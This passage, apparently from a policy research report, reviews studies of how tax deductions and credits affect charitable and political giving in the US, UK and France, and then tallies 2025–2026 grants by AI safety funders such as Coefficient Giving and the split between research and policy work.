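The average combines very different responses. Couples with between $10,000 and $20,000 of deductions in 2016 lost their tax incentive to give, but the larger standard deduction also cut their taxes. Their giving rose slightly, if it changed at all. Couples with between $20,000 and $30,000 of deductions were already close to the new standard deduction, so the law raised their after-tax cost of giving without making them much richer. Among those likely to stop itemizing, giving fell by $1,284.

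Han and colleagues calculated a separate elasticity for people who stopped itemizing. This group had been giving about $3,300 a year at an average tax rate of 23 percent. Their giving fell by about $2,000, and Han and colleagues treat about $1,600 of that as permanent. Measured against the midpoint between the old and new values, the permanent drop was 64 percent, while the price of giving rose by 26 percent. These rounded figures give an elasticity of about −2.5, and Han and colleagues report −2.6. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about −0.6 to −4.6.

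The response also depended on the cause. Gifts to religious congregations barely changed, with an elasticity of about −0.2 that could easily be zero. The elasticity for all other charities combined was about −0.65, and much of the drop was in gifts to groups that help people in need. The survey covers nine purposes besides religion, including health, education and the environment, but has no category for AI safety or for policy research.

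### Gifts moved forward in time

Congress passed the law in December 2017, and it took effect in January 2018. Donors who expected to lose the deduction could make their 2018 gifts in the last weeks of 2017 instead. The survey covers gifts from 2016 and 2018 but not 2017, so early gifts would make the lasting drop in giving look larger than it was.

Suppose a family normally gives $1,000 a year. The new law makes it cut its giving permanently to $900, and it also moves $25 of its 2018 giving into 2017. It then gives $1,025 in 2017 and $875 in 2018. Comparing 2018 with 2016 shows a drop of $125, although the permanent drop is only $100. Han and colleagues recover the permanent change by adding the rise in 2017 to the fall in 2018:

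permanent change = (*G*₂₀₁₈ − *G*₂₀₁₆) + (*G*₂₀₁₇ − *G*₂₀₁₆)

where *G* is giving in each year. In the example, −$125 + $25 = −$100, so 80 percent of the measured drop is permanent.

The survey has no 2017 figure, so Han and colleagues used other data to estimate how much of the 2018 drop was giving that donors had moved into 2017, then applied that percentage to their survey estimate. National totals suggest 26 percent, while tax data by zip code suggest only 10 to 12 percent. They settle on about 20 percent, which changes the elasticity from −0.8 to −0.6. Their versions of the correction give elasticities from −0.60 to −0.73, so the figure they emphasize is at the weak end. The same correction would reduce the annual loss from $20 billion to about $16 billion, the figure reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Likely Giving $16 Billion Less Each Year After Tax Law Change*.

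The 2025 tax law also gave donors a reason to give early, which creates the same problem for measuring its effect on AI safety funding. A drop in gifts to research charities between 2025 and 2026 would overstate donors' lasting response to the law unless the comparison accounted for early giving.

### Whether people give and how much: UK tax returns

British tax relief on donations has two parts. If a donor gives £80, the charity claims £20 from the government and receives £100. A donor who pays tax at 40 percent can then claim back another £20, so the £100 costs them £60. At a 50 percent rate, they can claim back £30 and the gift costs £50. The price of giving £1 to the charity is therefore one minus the donor's tax rate, as in the United States.

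In April 2010 the UK government raised the top tax rate from 40 to 50 percent on income above £150,000. It also began withdrawing a tax-free allowance from people with incomes above £100,000, which created a narrow band of income taxed at an effective rate of 60 percent. *More Giving or More Givers?* (Almunia, Guceri and colleagues, 2019) uses these changes to measure how donors respond. Its data cover every self-assessment tax return from 2005 to 2013, about 75 million. People with high incomes, the self-employed and some others file these returns. The main estimates cover only people who stayed in the higher tax brackets throughout, because basic-rate taxpayers gain nothing by reporting their gifts.

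When tax rates change, people may change how much they earn or report, which also changes their price of giving. To separate this effect from that of the tax change itself, the economists predicted each person's new tax rate from their income one to three years earlier.

Among people who reported gifts, a 1 percent rise in the price of giving reduced the amount given by an estimated 0.16 to 0.28 percent. It also reduced the share of people who reported any gift by 0.09 percent. Together, these estimates give a total price elasticity between −0.25 and −0.37.

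An early draft of the study put the total elasticity at about −1, a figure its authors have since dropped. In July 2017, Scharf, Lockwood and Almunia's *More Giving or More Givers?* (2017) reported elasticities of −0.2 for how much people give and −0.8 for whether they give. By January 2018, a revision by Almunia, Lockwood and Scharf had cut the second number to −0.1 and the total to about −0.35. The journal version, Almunia, Guceri and colleagues' *More giving or more givers?*, reports −0.2 and −0.1, or about −0.3 in total.

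The results are especially sensitive to whether the model adjusts for events that affected all taxpayers in a given year, such as the financial crisis. Without that adjustment, the estimated response of giving to its price rises to about −0.8, because it also includes the effects of everything else that changed top earners' giving in those years.

Donors also seem to have noticed some price changes more than others. People with incomes above £150,000 visibly increased their giving after the reform, but people in the 60 percent band did not, even though their price of giving fell twice as much, from 60p to 40p. Almunia and colleagues suggest that the band was less noticeable because it resulted from withdrawing an allowance rather than from an announced tax rate.

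Tax returns also omit gifts that donors never claim. Only 11 percent of people who filed these returns reported a gift, while about 60 percent of people in a national survey said they had given money to charity that year. Almunia and colleagues estimate that the time and trouble of claiming is equivalent to £47 for a typical donor. Some of the measured response may therefore come from people who start claiming for gifts they were already making.

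### Rebates and matches in experiments

Experimenters can set the price of giving directly, so they don't have to separate its effect from that of income. The July 2026 revision of the meta-analysis by Clochard and colleagues combines 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. The average elasticity is −0.73 for rebates and −2.44 for matches. The deduction is a form of rebate, so the rebate figure is the relevant one for tax policy. The reform in the UK study also worked almost entirely through the part that donors claim back.

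In theory, a rebate and a match that produce the same price of giving should have the same effect. In the experiments, many people seem to pick an amount and hardly adjust it to the subsidy. Suppose someone gives $50 whatever the offer. With a 1:1 match the charity receives $100, and with a 50 percent rebate it receives $50. When a paper does not report an elasticity, Clochard and colleagues divide the percentage change in the charity's income by the percentage change in price. For this donor, that gives −2 for the match and 0 for the rebate, even though the donor gave $50 both times. Much of the measured response to matches could therefore be the matching money itself rather than a change in what donors give. Consistent with this, the amounts people chose to give responded to price about equally under the two schemes.

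This formula also makes some experimental responses look stronger than those in tax studies. A donor who always spends the same amount of their own money has an elasticity of −1 by the usual measure. If the price falls by 50 percent, the charity receives twice as much from that donor, so the simple formula gives −2.

The gap between rebates and matches is smaller in field experiments than in laboratory ones, but it doesn't disappear. Clochard and colleagues suggest that people in laboratories read the offer more carefully, and that many field experiments involve previous donors who already understand both schemes.

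Publication bias probably inflates the averages. The least precise studies tend to report the strongest responses, which would happen if small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Clochard and colleagues estimate that if every study were perfectly precise, the pooled elasticity for rebates and matches together would be −1.12 instead of −1.75. If bias affected rebates in the same proportion, their average would shrink from −0.73 to about −0.47. The stronger responses in less precise studies could also reflect real differences between small and large studies, in which case the correction goes too far.

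The choice of studies also matters. An earlier version by Clochard and colleagues, from December 2025, used 151 estimates from 33 papers and found −0.87 for rebates and −1.98 for matches. Results vary so much between experiments that, according to the 2026 revision, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −4.3 to a small positive number.

Tax data show a stronger average response than the rebate experiments do. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving* (2024) combined 52 studies published between 1975 and 2023 and concluded that each extra dollar of tax benefit leads people to give $1.30 more, so charities gain more than the government gives up. Han and colleagues found the opposite for the 2017 law. Philanthropy Roundtable is an association of donors with an interest in keeping the deduction, but the age of the studies may matter more. Many date from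 when economists had to rely on tax rates that moved with income. The newer results, −0.6 in the United States and −0.3 in the UK, deserve more weight than the older average because they come from large reforms and better methods of separating the effect of tax rates from that of income.

### Donors' views of what taxes fund

A deductible gift reduces the donor's taxes, so the government has less to spend. Karol, Listo and Uler (2025), in *The Tax-Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving and the Allocation of Tax Revenues*, tested whether donors care about this. They gave each of 550 Americans 100 tokens, worth $1 in total, and asked how many they would give to an animal welfare charity. The tokens participants kept were taxed at 10, 25 or 50 percent, and the revenue went to a second charity, which changed from round to round. That charity might feed disaster victims, help wounded veterans,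 provide lawyers for immigrants, support the arts or oppose abortion.

At a 50 percent tax rate, giving one more token costs the participant half a token and takes the other half from the second charity. A higher tax rate makes giving cheaper for the participant but takes more from the second charity. When giving became cheaper, participants who disliked the second charity gave more, with a price elasticity of −0.20. Those who liked it or were neutral gave less, with an elasticity of +0.17.

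Donors who approve of what their taxes fund may therefore respond less to a deduction, or even give less because of it. The effect is probably much weaker outside the experiment, because participants saw exactly where the tax money went and were deciding about at most a dollar. Karol and colleagues note that most people know little about how the government spends its money. A donor who saves $350,000 in tax takes that sum from the federal budget as a whole, rather than from one program they like or dislike.

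### Applying the estimates to large donors

The table below uses these elasticities to estimate how much a top-bracket donor would give if the deduction ended and the price of giving a dollar rose from 65 cents to a dollar. The donor currently gives $1 million in cash. The calculation ignores the floor and assumes a constant elasticity.

| Own-price elasticity | Source | Gift without the deduction |
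|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Almunia and colleagues, UK higher-rate taxpayers | $879,000 |
| −0.6 | Han and colleagues, average | $772,000 |
| −0.73 | Clochard and colleagues, rebates | $730,000 |
| −1 | Benchmark | $650,000 |
| −2.6 | Han and colleagues, most responsive couples | $326,000 |

None of these estimates comes from people like the largest AI safety donors. The average person in the US survey earned about $93,000 and gave $1,670 a year. The survey matches tax records well for most itemizers but misses much of the giving by the top 10 percent. Han and colleagues also left out 28 people who had given away more than half of their income in any year, a group that could resemble some of the most committed safety donors. The UK data include the very rich, but the highest group with its own estimate is the top 5 percent of filers, which starts at an average income of about £96,000. In the January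 2018 version, that group's total elasticity is −0.4.

Large donors might respond either more or less than these averages. *Information Processing Costs in Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving* found that almost half of eligible taxpayers in a 2014 survey did not know they could deduct gifts. Donors with tax advisers do know, so they may respond more strongly. In the UK, too, the effect of price on the size of gifts grew with income. But *Tax Prices and Charitable Giving* (Meer and Priday 2020) found that households that always itemize are less sensitive to the tax treatment of gifts than households that switch. Most large donors always itemize, while the results for the 2017 law come from people who switched, so an elasticity of −2.6 is a poor guide to large donors.

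An average over thousands of people is also a poor guide to giving in a field with a few dominant funders. Suppose a foundation supplies $60 million of a field's $100 million from money it already holds, and doesn't respond to the deduction. If everyone else has an elasticity of −0.6, the elasticity for the whole field is only −0.24.

The US survey and the UK returns record gifts to charity but not to candidates, super PACs or lobbying groups, and participants in the experiments mostly chose between giving to a charity and keeping the money. All of this evidence therefore concerns how donors divide money between charity and everything else. Most of it suggests an elasticity weaker than −1, which would mean the deduction leaves donors with more money for other uses, including political gifts. This counts against the claim that the deduction drains money from politics. With the deduction, the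 donor in the table spends $650,000 of their own money on charity. At an elasticity of −0.6, they would spend $772,000 without it, leaving $122,000 less for everything else. The deduction could still reduce their political giving if they spent the extra money on themselves and also moved some of their political budget to charity. Only cross-price evidence, such as a survey experiment in France, can show whether donors do that.

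## Evidence on whether tax relief moves money between charity and politics

The most direct evidence comes from France, where a 2017 reform of the wealth tax made charitable gifts more expensive for many rich households but did not change the price of political gifts. Cagé and Guillot (2021) used tax returns to see whether these households then gave more to politics, in *Do the Rich Substitute Political Giving for Charitable Giving?* The figures here are from the December 2025 version of their paper.

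### The French wealth tax reform

France gives a 66 percent income tax credit for gifts to charities and for gifts to political parties and campaigns. A credit comes straight off the tax bill, so a €100 gift of either kind costs the donor €34. Before the reform, households that owed wealth tax could instead claim a credit of 75 percent against that tax, up to €50,000 a year, for gifts to many charities, so a €100 gift cost them €25. Political gifts never qualified for the wealth tax credit.

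The old wealth tax covered nearly all the assets of households worth more than €1.3 million. The reform kept the rates and the threshold but taxed only real estate. Of the 351,229 households that owed the tax on their 2016 wealth, 236,216 no longer owed it a year later. They lost the 75 percent credit, which raised their cost of giving a euro to charity by 36 percent, from 25 to 34 cents. The other 115,013, which serve as the comparison group, still owed tax on their property and kept the credit.

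The comparison group was richer and gave more to begin with, so Cagé and Guillot compared changes in giving rather than levels. This method (difference-in-differences) assumes that the two groups' giving would have moved in parallel without the reform. The groups' giving did move in parallel from 2013 to 2016. The tax data did not separate political gifts from charitable ones before 2013.

The reform also cut these households' taxes, and they might have given some of the savings to politics regardless of the after-tax cost of giving to charity. The average saving was €7,918 for households that no longer had to pay wealth tax and €10,598 for those that still did. To keep this from distorting the results, Cagé and Guillot studied only households whose wealth tax fell by no more than €15,000. That left 282,999 households with fairly similar savings.

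About 4 percent of these households made a political gift in an average year. After the reform, that share rose by 0.46 percentage points more among households that left the tax than among those that stayed. Among households that gave to politics, the average gift rose by about €38, or 7.9 percent, more for those that left the tax than for those that stayed.

### From the reform to a price effect

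Those figures show the effect of leaving the wealth tax, not of a given change in the price of charity. The price rose by about 27 percent on average rather than 36, because some households had not owed the tax in every earlier year and others had already reached the limit on the credit. To estimate the effect of price, Cagé and Guillot used leaving the tax as an instrument, meaning something that changes the price of charity but should not affect political giving in any other way. They first estimated how much leaving the tax raised each household's price, then how political giving changed with that estimated increase.

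With a single instrument, this amounts to dividing one effect by the other. Leaving the tax raised the logarithm of the price by 0.242 and the chance of a political gift by 0.46 points, so a 10 percent price rise increases the chance by

(0.46 / 0.242) × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.18 percentage points

The table gives the results for a 10 percent rise and for the full rise from 25 to 34 cents.

| Effect on political giving | Charity price up 10% | Charity price up from 25 to 34 cents |
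|---|---|---|
| Chance that a household gives | +0.18 points (4.5% of the mean) | +0.58 points (14.6%) |
| Average gift among those who give | +€14 (3%) | +€46 (10%) |

The estimated effect on the chance of giving (first row) is much more reliable than the effect on the size of gifts (second row). The first is about seven times its standard error. The second is based on 19,138 households and is less than twice its standard error, so a 95 percent confidence interval would include zero. Cagé and Guillot describe both results as significant at the 1 percent level, but in their tables the second is significant only at the 10 percent level.

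Together, the two effects imply a cross-price elasticity of about 0.8, so when giving to charity becomes 10 percent more expensive, political giving rises by nearly 8 percent. The positive sign means these households treat charity and politics as substitutes.

The amounts are small because the households gave little to politics to begin with. Cagé and Guillot estimate that the full price increase cut charitable gifts by €522 per household and raised political gifts by €7.40, so politics gained €1.42 for every €100 that charities lost. This was still a noticeable sum for the parties. Gifts claimed against the wealth tax fell by €267 million between 2016 and 2017, which at that rate implies about €3.8 million more for politics, or 8.6 percent of what wealth tax donors gave to politics in 2017. By comparison, the Socialist Party received €593,396 in donations that year.

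France's caps on political donations may have limited the effect. A person there can give at most €7,500 a year to parties and €4,600 to a campaign, while an American can give a super PAC any amount. The estimates held up when Cagé and Guillot excluded donors who had reached the cap, but that does not show what those donors would have done without it.

The method also depends on the reform having affected political giving only through the price of charity. That assumption may not be quite right, because the reform was a campaign promise of Emmanuel Macron, who won the presidency in 2017, and some households may have given to his party out of gratitude for being freed from the tax. Households in the comparison group saved similar amounts but still had to pay the tax. The tax data do not identify which parties received the money, so we can't use them to rule this out. Two checks give some reassurance.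 Dropping the election year of 2017 did not change the result, and the reform had no effect on trade union subscriptions, which might also have risen if the households freed from the tax had become more engaged.

### Differences by type of charity

If some people give to charity for political reasons, charities with political aims should lose the most when charitable tax relief shrinks. To test this, Cagé and Guillot collected the accounts of French foundations with state-recognized public utility status, which can qualify them for the wealth tax credit. They sorted the foundations by stated purpose into 11 categories, including research, health, religion and politics. About 6 percent fell under politics. One of these, iFRAP, studies how well public policies work, publicizes its findings and presses the government and parliament to adopt its proposals. Many AI policy institutes do similar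 work.

After the reform, donations to political foundations fell relative to those to other foundations. Cagé and Guillot put the relative drop in 2017 at 29 percent, but their coefficient of −0.257 corresponds to about 23 percent. The relative drop was, if anything, larger when they compared political foundations only with humanitarian and anti-poverty ones.

This gap has other possible explanations. Political foundations may depend more than others on the very rich, so more of their donors may have lost the 75 percent credit. Gifts to charities that help people in need have had a separate 75 percent income tax credit since 1989, so donors who no longer owed the wealth tax could still get the higher rate for some of the charities in the narrower comparison. The accounts also combine gifts from individuals with gifts from companies and other organizations. Cagé and Guillot call this part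 of their evidence only suggestive.

Gifts that qualified for the tax credit for helping people in need rose after the reform. They responded three to four times as strongly as political gifts to the higher price of giving to other charities, so donors were more willing to switch to a charity that still had generous tax relief than to switch to politics.

Cagé and Guillot also tested whether households were only moving a fixed giving budget to whatever had become relatively cheaper. Households that left the wealth tax could still claim a 66 percent income tax credit for both charitable and political gifts. If a fixed budget were the whole explanation, they argue, both kinds of gift claimed on income tax returns should have grown at a similar rate. The share of households claiming a charitable gift on these returns rose by 8 percent, while the share claiming a political gift rose by about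 12 percent. Average charitable claims did not change significantly. Cagé and Guillot conclude that some of the earlier charitable giving had political motives.

This test is weak because the percentages start from very different levels. In absolute terms, the share claiming a charitable gift rose by 3.9 percentage points and the share claiming a political gift by 0.5 percentage points. In addition, many of the new charitable claims may have been for gifts that households used to claim against the wealth tax.

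Evidence of political motives is stronger for corporate charity. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 7.1 percent of US corporate charitable giving is politically motivated, an amount nearly four times what corporate political action committees give each year. They found that company foundations gave less in a district for a time after its member of Congress left office. But a company that wants a legislator's goodwill has different motives from an individual worried about AI, so the percentage does not apply to AI safety donors.

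None of these comparisons isolates research charities. The French foundation data include a research category, but the main analysis pools it with the other non-political categories. The study of the 2017 US tax law found that gifts to other charities responded to the after-tax price of giving while gifts to congregations barely did, so the response varies by cause. A donor who funds AI research mainly to influence policy might behave like the supporters of French political foundations, while one motivated by scientific interest might be more likely to switch to another research charity, or not to switch at all.

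### Surveys in which the two kinds of giving rise together

An American study, *Do Charitable Subsidies Crowd Out Political Giving?* (Yörük, 2015), reached the opposite conclusion. It found that charitable and political giving are complements, so a higher price for charitable giving reduces both. It used five national surveys from between 1990 and 2001 that asked households about their gifts to charities and political organizations.

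The detailed results are in an earlier draft, Yörük (2011), *Do charitable subsidies crowd out political giving?*. It covers about 12,000 households, of which 74 percent gave to charity and 10 percent gave to politics. About 13 percent of charitable donors also gave to politics, compared with under 3 percent of people who gave nothing to charity. Among people who gave more than about $1,500 to charity, 27 percent also gave to politics.

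Such patterns could arise because some people are richer or more generous than others. To isolate the effect of price, Yörük calculated each household's tax price from its income, family situation and whether it itemized. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, he estimated a cross-price elasticity between −0.73 and −0.88, which implies that a 10 percent rise in the price of charity would reduce political gifts by 7 to 9 percent.

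As in the older studies of US tax rates, the after-tax price of giving to charity is hard to separate from income. It also depends on whether a household itemizes, which homeowners with large mortgages are more likely to do. The surveys recorded income only in 15 broad ranges, so the adjustment for income was rough. If people who are richer than their income range suggests give more to politics, a lower price of charitable giving will appear to increase political giving.

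The draft predicts that people have an almost 40 percent chance of making a political gift when giving a dollar to charity costs them 64 cents, and about a 10 percent chance when it costs them 85 cents. A 21-cent difference seems too small to make people four times as likely to give to politics, so the estimate probably partly reflects other differences between top-bracket itemizers and everyone else.

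Yörük checked for this problem and found that people in different tax brackets had about the same confidence in political parties. This is somewhat reassuring, but confidence in parties is a poor measure of political giving, since a wealthy critic of both parties may still give to a candidate.

Canadian tax records show the same association, though the research on them did not try to measure the effect of price. Christopher Dougherty studied returns from Ontario and Alberta between 2003 and 2017. He said in a PANL Perspectives interview, *Research Shows Increased Political Contributions Correlates with Increased Charitable Donations* (2025), that each kind of giving makes the other more likely. About ten times as many people gave to charity as to politics. Age, income and marriage were linked to both kinds of giving, which could explain part of the overlap.

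### Disasters and political advertising

*Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) looks for substitution without using taxes. It examines how political giving changes when a sudden event increases charitable giving, and how charitable giving changes when something increases political giving. The main data are American Red Cross donations and federal campaign contributions from 2006 to 2011.

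The first test used foreign natural disasters that killed at least 400 people, which prompt Americans to give but do not reduce their incomes. In the six weeks after a disaster, Red Cross donations rose by about 35 percent and political contributions fell by about 19 percent. Neither had changed noticeably in the two weeks before, as one would expect if the disasters were a surprise. Political advertising did not fall after disasters, so a pause in campaigning probably does not explain the drop in contributions.

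The second test compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of television market borders. These counties can be similar in most ways but see different amounts of political advertising because they get their television from different cities. Where campaigns spent 10 percent more on advertising, political contributions were about 0.2 percent higher and Red Cross donations were about 0.14 percent lower.

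Yildirim and colleagues convert these percentages into dollars. They estimate that an extra dollar for disaster relief takes 42 cents from politics, and an extra dollar for politics takes 33 cents from disaster relief. These amounts are far larger than the French €1.42 per €100, but they depend on a strong assumption that all disaster relief, estimated at $16,801 per county per week, changes by the same percentage as Red Cross donations. The average county in the data gave the Red Cross only $65 a week and gave politics $13,451. On those averages, the disaster effect would raise Red Cross donations by about $23 and reduce political donations by about $2,500, which is far too much for Red Cross gifts alone to explain.

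They also repeated the advertising test with all the charitable deductions that Americans reported to the IRS. Again, 10 percent more advertising went with a 0.14 percent drop in deductions, this time over a two-year election cycle, which makes it less likely that people merely postponed their gifts until after the election. But the drop is hard to explain as money moving from charity to politics. In this period, Americans gave about $294 billion a year to charity, and individuals gave about $1.55 billion a year to campaigns. If the percentages applied nationally, charities would lose hundreds of millions of dollars while campaigns gained about $3 million. Either advertising also discourages charitable giving in some other way or the estimate is too high.

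Laboratory experiments by Yildirim and colleagues avoid this problem of scale because the same people divided money between charity and politics. Each extra dollar participants gave to charity reduced their political gifts by 40 to 59 cents. This supports the idea that people see the two as alternatives, at least when they decide on both at once.

### Why the designs disagree

Both conclusions can come from the same people. Suppose one household gives $1,000 to charity and $100 to politics, and another gives nothing to either. A survey of the two would find that the household that gives to charity also gives to politics. If charity then becomes more expensive and the first household changes its gifts to $900 and $110, it has substituted political giving for some of its charitable giving, but a new survey would still find the same pattern.

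Yörük compared different households and tried to adjust statistically for their differences. Cagé and Guillot followed the same households before and after their price changed, so lasting differences in generosity, political interest or wealth cannot explain their result. Yildirim and colleagues make a similar criticism of the survey study and say their findings reverse it.

The studies also cover different populations. Average income in the American surveys was about $42,000, and most of the households did not itemize. The French study covers roughly the richest 1 percent. Tax relief may draw ordinary donors into public causes, including politics, while leading rich donors who already support many causes to shift money between them. Large AI safety donors are more like the French group than the American one.

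The disaster and advertising tests do not involve a change in price. After an earthquake, donors may neglect other causes for a few weeks because they are thinking about the victims or have just given, whereas a tax deduction lowers the price of giving. The tests therefore show that charitable and political giving compete, but they do not measure how much political giving would rise if charity became more expensive. The French estimate is the best available evidence on that, though it comes from a single reform and is imprecise about the size of gifts.

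### A survey experiment on ending the tax credit

A later French study asked people directly what they would do if tax relief disappeared. In April 2022, Cagé, Guillot and Huang (2026), in *Should Charitable and Political Donations Benefit from Similar Tax Treatments?*, surveyed 12,600 people who were representative of French adults. They explained the 66 percent credit to everyone, describing it to half the sample as a credit for charitable gifts and to the other half as one for political gifts. They then divided each half at random into four groups:

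- The first group answered under the existing credit.
- The second imagined that the government would refund 66 percent of a gift immediately.
- The third imagined that the government would add €2 for every euro given.
- The fourth imagined that the government had repealed the credit.

Everyone then said whether they would consider giving in the next 12 months and, if so, how much.

Under the existing credit, 42 percent of respondents would consider a gift to charity, and the average intended gift, including those who would give nothing, was about €112. Repeal reduced that average by €35 to €40, about a third, but had no measurable effect on political gifts. Cagé and colleagues conclude that the French credit for political gifts mostly rewards people who would give anyway, and they recommend ending it.

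That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because so few people give to politics. Under 6 percent of the group that kept the existing credit would consider a political gift, and only 393 people across all four political groups said they would give. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 2.7 percentage points or more, nearly half the starting level, so it could easily have missed a one-third drop in the number of political donors caused by repeal.

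The evidence on amounts is also thin. Cagé and colleagues write that they could have detected a change of about €16 in the average political gift. But the standard errors in their results range from €23 to €35, so only a change of at least €45 would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The average intended gift was €181.

One of the other schemes, an immediate refund, did raise the share willing to give to politics by about 3 percentage points, even though the price was the same as under the existing credit. But people who owe no income tax cannot use the credit, so the refund lowered their price. Political giving may therefore be more sensitive to price than the repeal result suggests.

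All the answers were hypothetical, and someone who says they would stop giving might carry on out of habit. The survey also took place days before a presidential election, when people were probably thinking more about politics than usual.

The experiment does not contradict the wealth tax study, because it did not test whether someone who gives less to charity would give more to politics. Each person in the survey answered questions about only one kind of gift, so the results show only how each kind of giving responds to its own tax relief. The results on political giving would be relevant to a US proposal to subsidize political gifts. Congress subsidized such gifts on a small scale until 1986, with a tax credit that Yörük puts at up to $50 for a single person and $100 for a couple.

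### The Sierra Club after 1966

The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, kept campaigning after gifts to it stopped being tax-deductible. In June 1966 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements against plans to build dams that would flood parts of the Grand Canyon. The IRS quickly warned that gifts to the club might no longer be deductible, and later withdrew its charitable status because of its lobbying. The club's membership roughly doubled by the end of the decade.

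This growth is weak evidence of how donors respond to price. Most members paid modest dues, and those who took the standard deduction lost nothing when the dues stopped being deductible. Large donors in high tax brackets had the most to lose, but they hardly affect a membership count. Membership could also have grown because the dispute with the IRS brought the club a great deal of publicity and public interest in the environment was growing fast.

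Large donors could also give to the separate Sierra Club Foundation, founded in 1960, which could still accept deductible gifts for charitable work. If a donor moved a $10,000 gift from the club to the foundation, the club's accounts would show a loss, but the two organizations together would have lost only the freedom to spend that money on lobbying. Measuring the ruling's effect would require tracking large donors' gifts to both organizations and comparing them with gifts to a similar group that kept its status. The case shows that a group with many small supporters can grow without deductibility, but not whether a group that depends on a few large donors could.

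## Grant records: how AI safety money is divided

Knowing how far AI safety funding tilts toward research helps in judging whether deductibility explains the tilt. Large grantmakers publish enough information to estimate how much they give and, more roughly, what they fund. But individuals who give directly to political groups often leave no public record of their donations.

### The main funders

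Manifund, a website where donors fund public project proposals, keeps a list of the field's main grantmakers. The table gives the figures from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
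| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (now the Transformative AI Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
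| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10 million |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, who then make the grants it recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz too. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

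Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping them find work in the field), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its announcement *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The largest grants in that announcement all go to research organizations. Resolution, a new group that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, gets $160 million. Redwood Research gets more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, gets $68 million over three.

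### Gaps and double counting

Manifund reached its $409 million figure for Coefficient by adding up two public grant lists, one for Coefficient's main AI fund ($324.3 million) and one for a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Some of the money may therefore have gone to risks other than AI, but the lists also leave out some large grants, including the one to Resolution. Coefficient's own figure for 2025, $351 million, is higher than the total listed for its main AI fund, even though Coefficient's description of that figure does not mention policy work.

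Many of the 2026 figures are plans or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a program that includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare.

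Some money also appears in the table twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that amount is in both rows. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture, and the $1.75 million is 0.3 percent of the 2025 total.

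A larger problem is that the table covers only grantmakers, not people and companies that give directly. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is missing, as is any donation an engineer makes to a lobbying group. Wealthy people who take Coefficient's advice may be missing too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post by a Coefficient grantmaker, mentions dozens of such funders, some with billions of dollars to give. If foundations rarely pay for political work, direct donors must supply most of its money, so the table probably understates political giving by more than it understates research funding.

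### Policy grants on Coefficient's list

The forum post that urges donors to stop funding research counted 158 grants by Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025 and found only three for policy work. The three went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, which runs a policy fellowship in Europe. The post relied on a search of the list for the word "policy", which misses many policy groups.

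A commenter who looked only at grants of more than $1 million named five other recipients: the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author accepted the correction and said the main aim was to find grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

The funder's own list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes at least four more policy grants: $1.6 million to SeedAI, $580,000 to the Australian group Good Ancestors Policy, $241,000 to a project on chip export controls, and a second grant to GovAI of $442,000. If all four date from 2025, Coefficient made at least 12 policy grants that year. The list now shows 189 grants for 2025, including back-dated ones added later, so policy grants would be at least 6 percent of the total, about three times the share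 given in the post.

The breakdown by dollar amount differs from the breakdown by number of grants. A batch of 24 grants on the list, apparently from around early 2025, totals $27.9 million. Judging by the titles and recipients, the money went to the following purposes.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research, policy training and support for policy groups | $11.2 million | 40% |
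| Research on AI trends and their effects | $7.7 million | 28% |
| Technical research and training | $5.6 million | 20% |
| Advocacy | $2.9 million | 10% |
| Other | $0.5 million | 2% |

This batch contains none of the year's largest research grants, so it is not typical of the year. MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient in 2025. FAR.AI, a research charity, received $28.7 million that September. Adding these two grants alone to the batch would cut policy research's share to about 12 percent and advocacy's to 3 percent.

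A single grant can also pay for several kinds of work. FAR.AI's grant covers technical researchers, a fellowship program and a governance team, according to the grant description copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that the governance team will work with policymakers on ways to check AI developers' safety claims. Neither document gives the team's share of the money.

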